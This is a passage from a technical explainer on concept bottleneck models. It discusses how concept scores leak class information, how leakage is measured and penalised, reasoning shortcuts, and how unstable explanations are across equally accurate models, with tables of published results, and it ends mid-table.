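In the example, the bill-colour score contains extra information about both the species and the underparts. Identifying the species takes 1.5 bits of information on average. The true bill colour provides 1 bit, while the score provides all 1.5. The true bill colour also provides 0.31 bits about whether the underparts are white, while the score provides 0.81, which is enough to determine whether they are.

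Trained models can leak just as much. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) used computer-generated pictures of objects with four possible shapes. The class was the object's shape, and the concepts were its colour and size, which reveal almost nothing about shape. Two models that passed only yes-or-no concept values to the classifier got 29.7% of the shapes right, a little better than guessing. A standard CBM with soft scores got every colour, size and shape right.

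### How the extra information gets in

Leakage became a research topic in 2021, when Mahinpei and colleagues showed that label predictors can use information hidden in soft scores. They also found weaker leakage with hard scores, according to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025). A year later, Havasi and colleagues linked leakage to incomplete concept sets. They proposed putting the missing information into a separate yes-or-no side channel and predicting hard concepts one after another, so that each prediction can use the earlier ones.

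Soft scores make leakage possible, and joint training makes it more likely, because the encoder can reduce the class error by adding information about the class to the concept scores. This lowers concept accuracy little as long as the "black bill" score stays above 0.5 for birds with black bills.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, looked for the causes on three synthetic datasets, where they could control how the class depends on the concepts:

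- Leakage was highest when training gave the concept loss little weight. More weight reduced it but never to zero, and with a weight above about 10, either leakage rose again or the model learned the task poorly.
- Unbounded scores leaked more than probabilities, even with the best weight for the concept loss.
- Removing about a third of the concepts increased leakage in all nine comparisons.
- When the researchers made the class depend on the concepts in a way that a linear label predictor cannot represent, leakage increased in seven of nine comparisons.

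The last result means that even a complete set of concepts can leak. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) illustrates why with a class that applies when exactly one of two concepts is present. No weighted sum of the two values separates this class from the rest. But if a side channel supplies "the first without the second" and "the second without the first", a linear layer only has to add them. So a simple label predictor, though easy to interpret itself, can push the complicated part of the calculation into activations that people can't interpret.

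Concept embedding models give the extra information far more room. They represent a concept by a vector, often of 16 numbers, instead of a single score. For each image and each concept $i$, the network computes a vector $v_i^+$ for "present", a vector $v_i^-$ for "absent" and a probability $p_i$ that the concept is present. The label predictor receives the mixture

$$v_i = p_i\,v_i^+ + (1-p_i)\,v_i^-.$$

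A person who sets $p_i$ to 1 selects the whole vector $v_i^+$, which differs from one image to the next. Training requires the vectors to predict whether the concept is present but doesn't limit what else they contain. Parisini and colleagues found that the vectors for a single yes-or-no concept formed clusters by class in every model they trained. Class accuracy depended on how much information the vectors contained about the class, not on concept accuracy. Putting more weight on the concept loss made inter-concept leakage worse, unlike in ordinary CBMs. They also point to a result from the paper that introduced these models: accuracy on CUB hardly changed when training used as few as a tenth of the concepts. The information that the other concepts would have supplied must have reached the label predictor in some other way.

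A side channel is the most visible way for extra information to reach the classifier, because that information doesn't have to be encoded in the named concepts' scores. Anyone can see the side channel in the model's design, but can't tell from the design how much the predictions depend on it.

### Measuring leakage

Accuracy doesn't reveal leakage. Parisini and colleagues compared pairs of models that were almost equally accurate, then gave each model's label predictor the true concepts. The last column shows how much less accurate each predictor was than one trained on the true concepts.

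| Dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy | Shortfall with true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of numbers | Probabilities, $\lambda$ = 5 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0.0 points |
| | Unbounded scores, $\lambda$ = 5 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 30.1 points |
| Flat shapes | Unbounded scores, $\lambda$ = 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0.0 points |
| | Unbounded scores, $\lambda$ = 0.5 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 13.9 points |
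| 3D objects | Probabilities, $\lambda$ = 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0.0 points |
| | Probabilities, $\lambda$ = 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 67.4 points |

The last two models predict every concept and class correctly, but one of them misclassifies most images when its scores contain only information about the concepts.

To measure leakage directly, Parisini and colleagues turn the two definitions into scores. The concepts-task leakage of concept $i$ is

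$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \left|\frac{I(\hat c_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right|,$$

where the entropy $H(y)$ is the total uncertainty about the class. For "black bill" in the cuckoo example, it is (1.5 − 1)/1.5, or 0.33. A similar formula for interconcept leakage compares the information that two scores share with the information that the two true concepts share. Because of the absolute value, a score with less information than the true concept also counts as leaky, so a poor detector can look like a model that hides something.

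Across models, the correlation between the concepts-task score and the shortfall in the table's last column ranged from 0.55 to 0.84, depending on the dataset. On all six datasets, it was stronger than the correlation for the Oracle Impurity Score, an older measure of how well each concept score predicts the other concepts. The interconcept score is less convincing, because its correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.86 and were no higher than the older measure's on three datasets.

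Makonnen and colleagues instead ask what the scores add once the true values of all the concepts are known:

$$I(y; \hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c).$$

They estimate this by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on both the true concepts and the scores, then comparing the classifiers' errors. On synthetic data, the estimates mostly fell as the researchers reduced the leakage they had built in. The estimates also depended on the choice of classifier, and some were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity. The researchers have not tested the measure on real data.

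The two approaches can disagree. In the cuckoo example, bill colour and underparts together identify all three species. If the model has both concepts, they leave no uncertainty about the species, so the measure of Makonnen and colleagues is 0 whatever the scores contain. It would also be 0 for any model on CUB's species-wide labels, because those labels identify the species too. The concepts-task score for "black bill" would still be 0.33. This single-concept score is more useful for judging an explanation, because the explanation attributes each contribution to one concept. A "black bill" contribution that partly reflects the underparts is misleading even if another score in the model covers the underparts.

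### Hard scores and independent training

The oldest remedy is to train the label predictor on the true concepts and give it only yes-or-no scores in use, so that it never learns to distinguish scores such as 0.6 and 0.9 and never receives them. Parisini and colleagues measured leakage indistinguishable from zero in such models on all their datasets. Mahinpei and colleagues found that yes-or-no scores also leak, but a difference in training method may explain the apparent conflict. An encoder trained together with the label predictor can encode the class in yes-or-no scores by getting certain concepts wrong for certain classes. A label predictor trained only on true concepts has not learned to infer the class from those errors.

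On the synthetic data, hard models were about as accurate as soft models with a strong concept loss, except where a linear label predictor was too simple for the task. With such a predictor on the 3D objects, hard models reached 85.4% accuracy and soft models 99.8%. The soft models' higher accuracy involved leakage, since a linear layer could not have reached 99.8% from the true concepts.

### Penalties on extra information

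Other remedies keep soft scores but penalise what they contain beyond the concept. Almudévar and colleagues observe that an ordinary concept loss only requires a score to predict its concept. In the worst case, the score could encode the entire image and still satisfy it. Their Minimal CBM adds a penalty with weight $\gamma$:

$$\gamma \sum_j \big(g_j(x) - m(c_j)\big)^2,$$

where $m(c_j)$ is 3 if concept $j$ is present and −3 if it is absent. The penalty pulls the scores of all black bills towards the same value, whether they belong to cuckoos or crows. Training also adds random noise to the scores, which blurs any small differences that remain.

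The researchers left some attributes off the concept list and tested whether the scores contained information about them. In the table, the first percentage in each cell is the share of uncertainty about these attributes that the scores remove beyond what the true concepts remove. The second is class accuracy.

| Dataset | Standard CBM | Minimal CBM, low $\gamma$ | Medium $\gamma$ | High $\gamma$ |
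|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D objects | 18.1%, 100% | 2.5%, 100% | 0.2%, 32.2% | 0.0%, 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5%, 73.8% | 18.0%, 72.4% | 18.1%, 70.8% | 17.6%, 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8%, 77.6% | 3.4%, 78.3% | 2.8%, 77.4% | 2.4%, 73.5% |

On the 3D objects, the penalty works when it is strong enough. Accuracy drops to about what colour and size can support, as it should for a model that uses only those concepts. At the low setting, the measure misses information about shape. It tests only for the left-out attributes, the colours of the floor and walls, and the scores contain little information about those. But the model still identifies every shape, so its scores must still contain the shape.

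The penalty reduced leakage much less on photographs. Leakage on CIFAR-10 barely changed, and Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to remove completely when images vary a lot. On CUB, the strongest penalty lowered accuracy by about 4 points and the leakage measure by 1.4 points, the latter not much more than its margin of error.

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, penalise the information that the concept layer contains about the image. They maximise

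$$I(Z;C) + I(C;Y) - \beta\, I(X;C),$$

where $X$ is the image, $Z$ the network's internal features, $C$ the concept layer's output and $Y$ the class. The middle term needs watching, because it rewards information about the class, and task leakage is an excess of exactly that. The concept labels used in training have to keep it in check.

On CUB, one version of the method raised the class accuracy of a jointly trained soft CBM from 70.8% to 72.7% and its concept accuracy from 95.6% to 96.1%. The Oracle Impurity Score fell from 4.69 to 2.01, but the evidence on leakage is weak. Parisini and colleagues found that this score stays well above zero even for hard, independently trained models, and that the other measure Galliamov and colleagues use, the Niche Impurity Score, tends to be lower for models that leak more. Galliamov and colleagues also report that plain CBMs retained less information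 about the image than the penalised versions, the opposite of what the last term is meant to achieve. They suggest that plain CBMs discard useful information and that their method is more selective. It is unclear whether the gains in accuracy come from less leakage.

The third approach adds the leakage score to the training loss. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) introduces f-CBM, which classifies pairs of images and texts using CLIP's two encoders. f-CBM penalises the square of the concepts-task leakage score, using an estimate of mutual information that changes smoothly with the concept scores so that training can reduce the leakage. It also replaces the linear label predictor with a Kolmogorov–Arnold layer. Each concept still makes a separate contribution to each class, and the contributions still add up, but a learned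 curve replaces the fixed weight, so a contribution can level off at high concept scores.

Moreau and colleagues give an example from news articles about sports, music, food and technology. Early in training, the score for "athletic performance" was highest for sports, as expected, but it also separated the other three subjects. Once the penalty took effect, those three subjects had nearly the same scores.

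In tests on the news articles, the penalty cut task leakage from 0.279 to 0.075, while accuracy fell only from 98.2% to 98.0%. The curves helped too, lowering leakage from 0.208 to 0.145 and halving the concept error. This supports the idea that an overly simple label predictor encourages leakage. The next table gives class accuracy and task leakage for whole models:

| Data and size of CLIP | Independent CBM | Label-Free CBM | f-CBM |
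|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, small | 97.3%, 0.027 | 98.1%, 0.388 | 97.7%, 0.005 |
| 15 bird species, small | 66.2%, 0.032 | 69.8%, 0.063 | 79.3%, 0.026 |
| 15 bird species, large | 72.3%, 0.025 | 76.7%, 0.086 | 85.3%, 0.045 |

f-CBM combines low leakage with good accuracy, although on birds with the larger network it leaked more than the independent model. Two features of the test flatter it. It was trained to minimise almost the same quantity that the test measures. And the "true" concepts are similarity scores from CLIP and a text model, which may themselves depend on the class. A low value means that f-CBM's scores add little information about the class to those labels. If the label for "athletic performance" already separates food from technology, the measure will not count this as leakage.

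### The case for allowing some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga, who led the work on concept embedding models, argues that leakage is not always a fault, because concept sets are normally incomplete. Labels are expensive, and nobody can foresee every concept that a future task will need. Concept lists from language models don't solve the problem, since classifiers that use them are still less accurate than ordinary networks, and specialised fields may need concepts that general models lack. User studies suggest that people prefer accurate models to interpretable ones, so a practical model needs some way to use the information about the class that the input contains but the concepts leave out, $I(Y;X\mid C)$.

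What matters, on this view, is where that information goes. Suppose the representation of concept $i$ consists of a part $\bar C_i$, which changes when someone corrects the concept, and a residual $R_i$, which doesn't. Write $R$ for all the residuals, and let the subscript $-i$ stand for all concepts other than $i$. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions:

$$\text{Sufficiency:}\quad I(Y;R\mid C)\approx I(Y;X\mid C),$$

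$$\text{Localisation:}\quad I(Y;\bar C_i\mid R_i,\hat C_{-i})\approx I(Y;C_i\mid C_{-i}).$$

Sufficiency means that the residuals supply all the information about the class that is in the image but not in the concepts. Localisation means that the concept part adds as much information about the class to the rest of the representation as the true concept adds to the other concepts. Residuals that could identify the class on their own would satisfy sufficiency but not localisation, because the concept part would have nothing left to add.

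To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the joint training loss. It is the class error when the true values replace all the concepts and the residuals stay as they are:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{int}} = \mathbb E\big[L_Y\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\big)\big].$$

A short proof connects this term to sufficiency. It assumes that interventions replace only the concept part and that the label predictor is flexible enough. With the standard classification loss, the lowest value that the label predictor can reach is the uncertainty about the class that remains once the concepts and residuals are known:

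$$H(Y \mid C, R) = H(Y \mid C) - I(Y;R\mid C).$$

The model cannot change $H(Y\mid C)$, so it can reduce the loss only by putting more of the missing information into the residuals.

There is no such proof for localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and that using the concept values they receive is simpler than encoding the same information again in the residuals. In one experiment that supports this, Espinosa Zarlenga trained a network without any concept loss, but used the new term to overwrite 22 of its units with true concept values. The network's own activations in those units came to track the concepts, with an average area under the ROC curve of 80.8%, where 50% is chance.

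The main test compares an independent CBM with 22 concepts to a hybrid model that adds 500 unnamed activations, both on CUB. The concepts come from 7 randomly chosen attribute groups out of 28, so they might include a bird's wing colour but not its bill shape. Both label predictors are linear, so Espinosa Zarlenga could also compare the five inputs with the largest weights for each species.

| Model | Species accuracy | Concept accuracy (area under the ROC curve) | Top-five inputs shared with an independent CBM |
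|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 47.6% | 93.90% | 4.45 (with a different random start) |
| Hybrid with the new term | 73.3% | 93.65% | 4.31 |
| Hybrid without the new term | – | – | 2.01 |

Two random sets of five inputs from the hybrid's 522 would share about 0.05 inputs on average, so an overlap of 4.31 is far above chance. It is almost as high as the overlap between two independent models, and the two overlaps were also close for lists of other lengths. Unlike many leaky models, the hybrid also became more accurate when it received correct concepts.

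Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that nobody has specified a sense in which this model is less interpretable than the independent one. When concepts are missing, neither model's concepts can fully explain the class, and experts also give partial explanations. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage could let a model exploit accidental patterns in the data, but regards this as a general problem with neural networks.

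The argument shows that not all leakage ruins a model. It is also a good reason to keep the missing information in a separate channel. If the unnamed activations carry that information, a "black bill" score doesn't have to distinguish crows from cuckoos, and its name can remain accurate.

### What the overlap in weights leaves out

A list of the five largest weights doesn't show how much the other 517 inputs contribute. Suppose five named concepts each add 2 to a species' total and each of the 500 unnamed activations adds 0.1. The top five are all named, but together they add only 10, while the unnamed activations add 50. Similarly, nearly all of the dense Label-Free CBM's total for a picture of a poodle came from concepts outside the top ten.

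Weights are also a poor guide to contributions when the inputs have different ranges. The concept scores lie between 0 and 1, but the hybrid model's design doesn't limit the unnamed activations to this range. A weight of 0.5 on an activation of 20 contributes more than a weight of 5 on any concept score.

Debot and Marra distinguish two kinds of interpretability that this test does not separate. A model is functionally interpretable if people can follow the step from its inputs to the class, as with a linear layer. Its predictions are representation interpretable only to the extent that those inputs have a known meaning. A linear layer that predicts the class from a single unnamed activation is easy to follow, but it does not explain the prediction.

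They propose a Sidechannel Independence Score for the second kind. The model classifies each input twice, once normally and once with side-channel values that don't depend on the input. These can come from the average behaviour of the side channel on the training data. The score is the share of inputs for which the predicted class stays the same:

$$\mathrm{SIS} = P\big(\hat y_{\text{normal}}(x) = \hat y_{\text{concepts only}}(x)\big).$$

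It counts only changes of class, so a side channel that merely makes the model more confident has no effect on it.

Espinosa Zarlenga doesn't report such a score for the hybrid model, but the accuracy figures suggest an upper limit. When the hybrid's full prediction and its prediction from concepts alone agree, both are right or both are wrong, so their accuracies can differ by at most the share of inputs on which they disagree. If the hybrid's concepts alone were no more accurate than the independent CBM, the two accuracies would differ by at least 25.7 points, and the score would be at most about 74%. The side channel would then determine the species in at least a quarter of the pictures, and possibly in many more.

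Debot and Marra tested several models with side channels, including concept embedding models, on photographs of faces and on a task of adding two handwritten digits. When they trained the models only for accuracy, the scores were low, even on the digit task, where the concepts determine the answer and the label predictor was flexible enough to compute it. They also warn that a model can respond well to corrected concepts while its side channel still contains much of the information about the class. Espinosa Zarlenga's results with corrections therefore don't show how much the hybrid depends on its unnamed activations.

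They then added a penalty for disagreement between the two predictions, which lets developers choose how much accuracy to give up for independence from the side channel. For digit addition, a linear label predictor offered no good compromise, since it was either accurate and completely dependent on the side channel or independent and very inaccurate. For faces, the accuracy loss could be tiny. A linear model that predicted whether a person looked young was 84.94% accurate without the penalty, and many of its largest weights belonged to unnamed activations. With the penalty, it was 84.75% accurate, and its largest weights belonged to concepts such as grey hair.

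## Whether training determines one set of concepts and associations

Many models can fit the same data equally well, even without leakage or a side channel. If their explanations for the same prediction differ, the explanation a user sees depends on which model the developer happened to train.

### Concepts that always occur together

Suppose every bird in the training data has both black wings and a black tail, or neither, and the encoder scores both concepts perfectly. These invented weights for "crow" then fit the data equally well:

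| Weights: black wings, black tail | Contribution with both | With neither | With black wings only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0 | +4 | 0 | +4 |
| 2, 2 | +4 | 0 | +2 |
| 0, 4 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| 7, −3 | +4 | 0 | +7 |

The models differ only in the last column, and the training data contains no bird of that kind. Yet one model's explanation attributes the prediction to the wings, another's attributes it to the tail, and the last model's treats a black tail as evidence against a crow.

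A sparse penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights. This gives 10 for the last row and 4 for each of the others, so it rules out the last row but leaves the others tied. Small differences between the scores break the tie. If tails are harder to see and the encoder gives a black tail only 0.8, the tail alone would need a weight of 5 to contribute +4, and an even split would need 2.22 on each concept, or 4.44 in total. Putting the whole weight of 4 on the wings gives the smallest total. The tail is then missing from the explanation only because the encoder gave it a lower score. Standardising the scores removes the difference in scale, but then the choice can depend on which score fits a few training images slightly better.

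Real concepts rarely coincide perfectly, but strong correlation causes much the same problem. Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, analysed it for linear models of physical data. Let $C$ be the matrix of correlations between the inputs, with eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ and eigenvectors $u_k$. The random variation of the fitted weights from one dataset to the next follows the inverse matrix,

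$$C^{-1} = \sum_k \frac{1}{\lambda_k}\, u_k u_k^{\top},$$

so it is largest in directions with small eigenvalues. Two inputs with a correlation of 0.98 have eigenvalues of 1.98, for their sum, and 0.02, for their difference. The difference between their weights therefore varies about ten times as much as the sum of their weights. Predictions hardly suffer, because the inputs themselves seldom differ.

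On data about superconductors and glass-forming liquids, Sharma and colleagues found that nearly identical physical quantities could receive large weights of opposite sign. This can happen in models that predict new data well, so it isn't necessarily a sign of overfitting. Ridge regression, which penalises squared weights, suppresses the unstable directions. In the crow example, it would give wings and tail a weight of 2 each. These weights are stable, but the data contain no evidence that wings and tail matter equally. Sharma and colleagues also found that the pattern of weights can change with the strength of the penalty while accuracy stays nearly the same.

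Correlation also misleads audits of ordinary networks, as the TCAV scores for coloured bars showed. *ICON decomposition* (2026) presents a method meant to separate concepts that influence a prediction from those that merely appear alongside them in the audit images. The method needs only a few hundred annotated samples, but it is not yet known when its results can be interpreted as causal.

### Correct classes from wrong concepts

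So far, the concept scores have been correct and only the weights have been uncertain. Without concept labels, the scores can also be wrong, because the label predictor can compensate for their errors.

Take the first cuckoo example and suppose that the encoder has swapped two concepts: its "black bill" score measures how yellow the bill is, and its "yellow bill" score how black. The photograph of the Black-billed Cuckoo now scores 0.1 for "black bill", 0.9 for "yellow bill" and 0.8 for "white underparts". If the label predictor has swapped the weights as well, the species' total is

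$$0.1 \times (-2) + 0.9 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2.4,$$

exactly as before. The model makes the same predictions on every image, but it explains a Black-billed Cuckoo by its yellow bill.

Fixing the rule in advance prevents the weights from adapting, but the model can still learn the wrong concepts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. Because the rule treats the two alike, an encoder that reports every pedestrian as a red light and every red light as a pedestrian still makes the car stop exactly when it should. This is called a reasoning shortcut, meaning that the model follows the rule and predicts the right class, but its concepts don't have their intended meanings. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023)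 analysed such shortcuts systematically.

The fault becomes dangerous when someone reuses the concepts. Suppose a new rule lets the car proceed in an emergency if no pedestrian is on the road. In an emergency with a green light and a pedestrian ahead, the encoder that swaps the two concepts outputs a red light and no pedestrian, so the car drives on.

Shortcuts can also occur without a symmetrical rule. If a model learns to add handwritten digits from only two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, it can read the 4 as 3, the 5 as 6, the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. More varied examples would rule out this reading, but under the original rule, no amount of data about when to stop would distinguish pedestrians from red lights.

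### When training must find both the concepts and the rule

In most concept bottleneck models the label predictor is learned, which leaves more room for error. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, studied this case. They describe a model by two maps. The map $\alpha$ takes the true concepts $g$ of an input to the concepts that the encoder reports, and $\beta$ takes the reported concepts to a class. If $\beta^*$ is the true rule, a model fits the class labels perfectly when

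$$\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta^*(g)$$

for every combination $g$ in the training data. Many pairs of maps can satisfy this equation.

Bortolotti and colleagues say that a pair has the intended semantics if the reported concepts match the true ones, apart from their order and the labels of their values, and $\beta$ undoes those changes. The swapped bills are harmless by this definition, because the concepts in their set-up have no names until someone matches them to annotations. A model that already displays names must also match them to the right concepts.

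A joint reasoning shortcut is a pair of encoder and label predictor that fits the training data perfectly but lacks the intended semantics. In the paper's main example, the model sees two handwritten digits and predicts whether their sum is odd. The encoder can output just 1 for each odd digit and 0 for each even one, which merges the ten digits into two values, and renaming those values cannot recover the digits. If the training data never shows an even digit followed by an odd one, the label predictor can subtract the second value from the first. The result is 0 for two even or two odd digits and 1 for an odd digit followed by an even one, which fits all the training data. The rule fails on the missing combination, where the result is −1.

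The researchers counted the possible shortcuts for versions of this task with few digits, all combinations being present:

| Version | Rule fixed | Rule learned | Rule learned, ignoring unused entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 63 | about 111,000 | about 127 |
| Twice as many digits | about 262,000 | about 5 × 10²⁰ | about 4.2 million |

The numbers in the middle are enormous mostly because they include rules that differ only for concept values the encoder never outputs. Without those duplicates, learning the rule doubles the number of shortcuts in the small version and multiplies it by 16 in the larger one.

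Their main theorem gives conditions under which every perfectly trained model has the intended semantics:

- The input determines the true concepts without ambiguity.
- The true concepts determine the class.
- The label predictor gains nothing from hedging. When the encoder spreads its probability over two sets of concepts that lead to different classes, the predictor is never more confident than it would be for one of them alone.
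- No joint shortcut exists among models whose two maps are deterministic, meaning that they always give a single definite answer.

These conditions are hard to meet with photographs. A hidden leg violates the first condition, and an incomplete set of concepts violates the second. Checking the last condition requires knowing the true rule and which combinations of concepts appear in the training data.

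### Experiments with digits and shapes

Bortolotti and colleagues compared the odd-or-even task with adding two digits, a task that has no shortcuts. They trained the models without concept labels, matched the learned concepts to the true digits as well as possible, and tested the learned rule by feeding it the true digits. All values are F1 scores, which measure accuracy by balancing false alarms against misses and equal 1 for perfect answers.

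| Model | Addition: class, concepts, rule | Odd or even: class, concepts, rule |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | 0.98, 0.99, 1.00 | 0.90, 0.09, 0.54 |
| Self-explaining network | 0.97, 0.80, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.49, 0.53 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning, which learns a truth table | 0.96, 0.98, 1.00 | 0.94, 0.07, 0.52 |
| DeepProbLog, with the correct rule supplied | 0.98, 0.99, – | 0.99, 0.43, – |

On the addition task, the class labels were enough to recover the digits. On the odd-or-even task, every model predicted the class well from poorly learned concepts, and the learned rules did about as well as guessing when given the true digits. Giving the models the correct rule only partly helped. Results were similar on computer-generated scenes of two to four objects, where the class depends on logical combinations of shape, colour, material and size. On these scenes, the concept bottleneck model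 scored 0.99 for the class, 0.19 for the concepts and 0.01 for the rule.

The good result on addition also depended on an extra training term that encourages the concept bottleneck to use all ten digit values. Without that term, the model's class score was still 0.98, but its concept score fell to 0.74 and its rule score to 0.37. The theorem covers only models that fit perfectly and meet its condition on the label predictor, so a model that is very accurate but not perfect isn't guaranteed to learn good concepts, even on a task without shortcuts.

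Several common remedies failed on the odd-or-even task:

- Reconstruction, which requires the model to redraw the image from its concepts and some details of style, improved neither the concepts nor the rule.
- Spreading the scores evenly over the possible values had no clear benefit either.
- Contrastive learning, which trains the model to give altered copies of an image the same concepts, stopped it from merging digits. The separate values still didn't correspond to the right digits.
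- Combining all three did no better for the concepts or the rule.
- Training the label predictor on true digits and their classes was similarly ineffective.

All these models already processed each digit separately, which is one remedy because it prevents the encoder from mixing up information about the two digits. Another is to train on several tasks that share concepts. For example, a model that must also add the digits could not represent them only as odd or even. However, suitable extra tasks are often hard to find.

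### What concept labels add

Labels for all concepts force the encoder to report the right ones. They don't determine the rule if the training data lacks certain combinations. Bortolotti and colleagues showed this on the version of the task without even–odd pairs, using the concept bottleneck:

| Concept labels | Label predictor also trained on true digits | Class score, familiar pairs | Class score, even–odd pairs |
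|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| None | yes | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| All | no | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| All | yes | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Even when every digit was labelled, the model got most of the new pairs wrong. It predicted new pairs well only when it had both kinds of supervision. The same problem arises with the crow's wings and tail, because perfect concept labels don't determine the weights if the two always occur together.

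The number of labels the encoder needs seems to depend on which concepts they cover. In the same biased task, labelling two of the ten digits left the concept score at 0.07, about as low as without labels. Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, covered every concept with only one labelled image each, plus altered copies of it. In one of their tasks, the model learns from pairs of digit images labelled only with their sum. A sum of 10 allows nine pairs of digits, from 1 and 9 to 9 and 1. Their method scores each possible pair by how closely the two images resemble the labelled examples of those digits, and trains the encoder mainly on the pairs that fit best.

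Digit accuracy rose to 96%, compared with 27% for an earlier method that searches the possible pairs without labelled examples. On small Sudoku boards made of handwritten digits, it rose from 32% to 99%. These conditions are favourable because the rule is known in advance and handwritten 7s look much alike. A single photograph of a "striped wing" would be less representative of striped wings in general.

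### Retraining the same model

Labeling every image with concepts doesn't make explanations unique either. In *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained ten bottleneck models from different random starts. They kept those within about 1.5 percentage points of the best in both class and concept accuracy. Researchers call all the models within such a margin the Rashomon set. Feng and colleagues listed the ten concepts that most influenced each model's predictions, then counted how many different concepts appeared across the lists.

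| Models | Animals (AwA2) | CUB | CIFAR-10 | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained from different random starts | 43 | 51 | 36 | 36 |
| Trained to differ | 59 | 63 | 61 | 57 |

If the lists agreed completely, they would cover 10 concepts. Ten random lists from the animal dataset's 85 concepts would cover about 61 on average. Ordinary retraining therefore gave explanations that overlapped more than chance but were far from the same. They were less stable than those of Espinosa Zarlenga's 22-concept bird models, which shared most of their top five concepts. This is probably because a larger set of concepts offers more substitutes.

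The second row comes from a method designed to produce varied models. It trains ten models together on a shared network, each with its own small set of adjustable weights, and penalises them for giving the same image similar concept scores. On animals, the models' lists overlapped about as little as random ones. For "beaver", one model relied mainly on the absence of traits such as flying and stripes, while another relied partly on chewing teeth and small size. The concept predictions in these examples were all correct. Equally accurate explanations can therefore differ this much, but these models were trained to differ, so the results don't show how much such explanations usually differ.

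Leakage doesn't seem to explain the variety. On the animal dataset, the task leakage score averaged 0.157 for these models and 0.184 for models trained the same way without the penalty.

The choice of model also mattered in practice. When Feng and colleagues reversed the signs of five concept scores on tiger pictures, some models lost no accuracy and others lost up to 99.5 percentage points. On pictures of faces, ten models of similar accuracy differed in fairness, with the gap between two groups in how often the model correctly detected an attribute ranging from 0.001 to 0.059.

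Feng and colleagues repeated their search with another type of network and again found varied explanations. However, they only compared models of the same type, so their results don't show whether changing the architecture alters explanations more than changing the random start. Changing the concept list can alter explanations completely with little loss of accuracy, as when Tapli and colleagues used random strings as concepts.

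When a network discovers concepts without labels, retraining can also change which concepts it finds. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared sparse autoencoders trained on the same language model from different random starts. Many features recurred, but others did not, and few recurred when the language model had random weights. Even features that don't recur can receive plausible descriptions, so a plausible description is no evidence that a second run would find the same concept.

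### Concept frustration

An association can also change because a concept is missing from the list. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) studies missing concepts that contradict how the known ones seem to relate. Its example is a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and knows only the distances to the North and South Poles. On the Earth's surface, moving closer to one pole means moving away from the other. Going underground shortens both distances at once, which makes no sense to someone without a concept of depth.

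In a simplified mathematical model, they derive the best weights for the known concepts when others are missing:

$$\phi = \psi_k + B_{kk}^{-1} B_{ku}\, \psi_u.$$

Here $\psi_k$ and $\psi_u$ are the true weights of the known and unknown concepts, $B_{kk}$ contains the covariances among the known concepts, and $B_{ku}$ contains those between known and unknown concepts. The second term is the part of the missing concepts' effect that is attributed to the known concepts. Suppose one known concept has a true weight of 1 and one missing concept has a true weight of 2, both standardised. If their correlation is 0.5, the known concept's best weight is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. At −0.5 it is 0, and at −0.8 it is −0.6. The same concept can therefore have a positive, negative or zero weight for the class, depending on which concepts the developer left out.

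To detect frustration in practice, Parisini and colleagues compare the directions of two known concepts with those of unnamed features from a sparse autoencoder. They weight each direction by its effect on the class prediction of an ordinary network. Let $Z_{12}$ be the similarity of the two known concepts, and $S_{1j}$ and $S_{2j}$ their similarities to feature $j$. The three are frustrated if

$$\mathrm{sign}(Z_{12}) \neq \mathrm{sign}(S_{1j}\, S_{2j}).$$

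For the traveller, the two distances are negatively related to each other, but both are negatively related to depth, so the product on the right is positive.

Across 600 simulated datasets, frustration lowered the accuracy of bottleneck models, increased their concept errors and distorted the relations between their concept scores. An ordinary network was about as accurate with frustration as when the missing concepts reinforced the known relations, so frustration had not made the task harder.

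The evidence from real data is weaker. The researchers chose three concepts for detecting sarcastic headlines and three for telling gulls from terns in CUB (white upperparts, a gull-like shape and a solid wing pattern). In both tasks, adding the third concept to a model with the other two reduced the frustration between those two (p = 0.0488 in each case). Both p-values are barely below the usual threshold of 0.05, and each comes from ten overlapping training sets. The researchers had also picked concepts whose correlations already formed a frustrated triple. The results suggest that a missing concept can distort how a model represents the others, but not that the measure can find an unknown missing concept in a new task.

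### Which differences reach the user

Two equally accurate models can differ in ways that matter very differently to someone reading their explanations:

| Difference between two models | Effect on the displayed explanation |
|---|---|
| Order of the units inside the concept layer | None |
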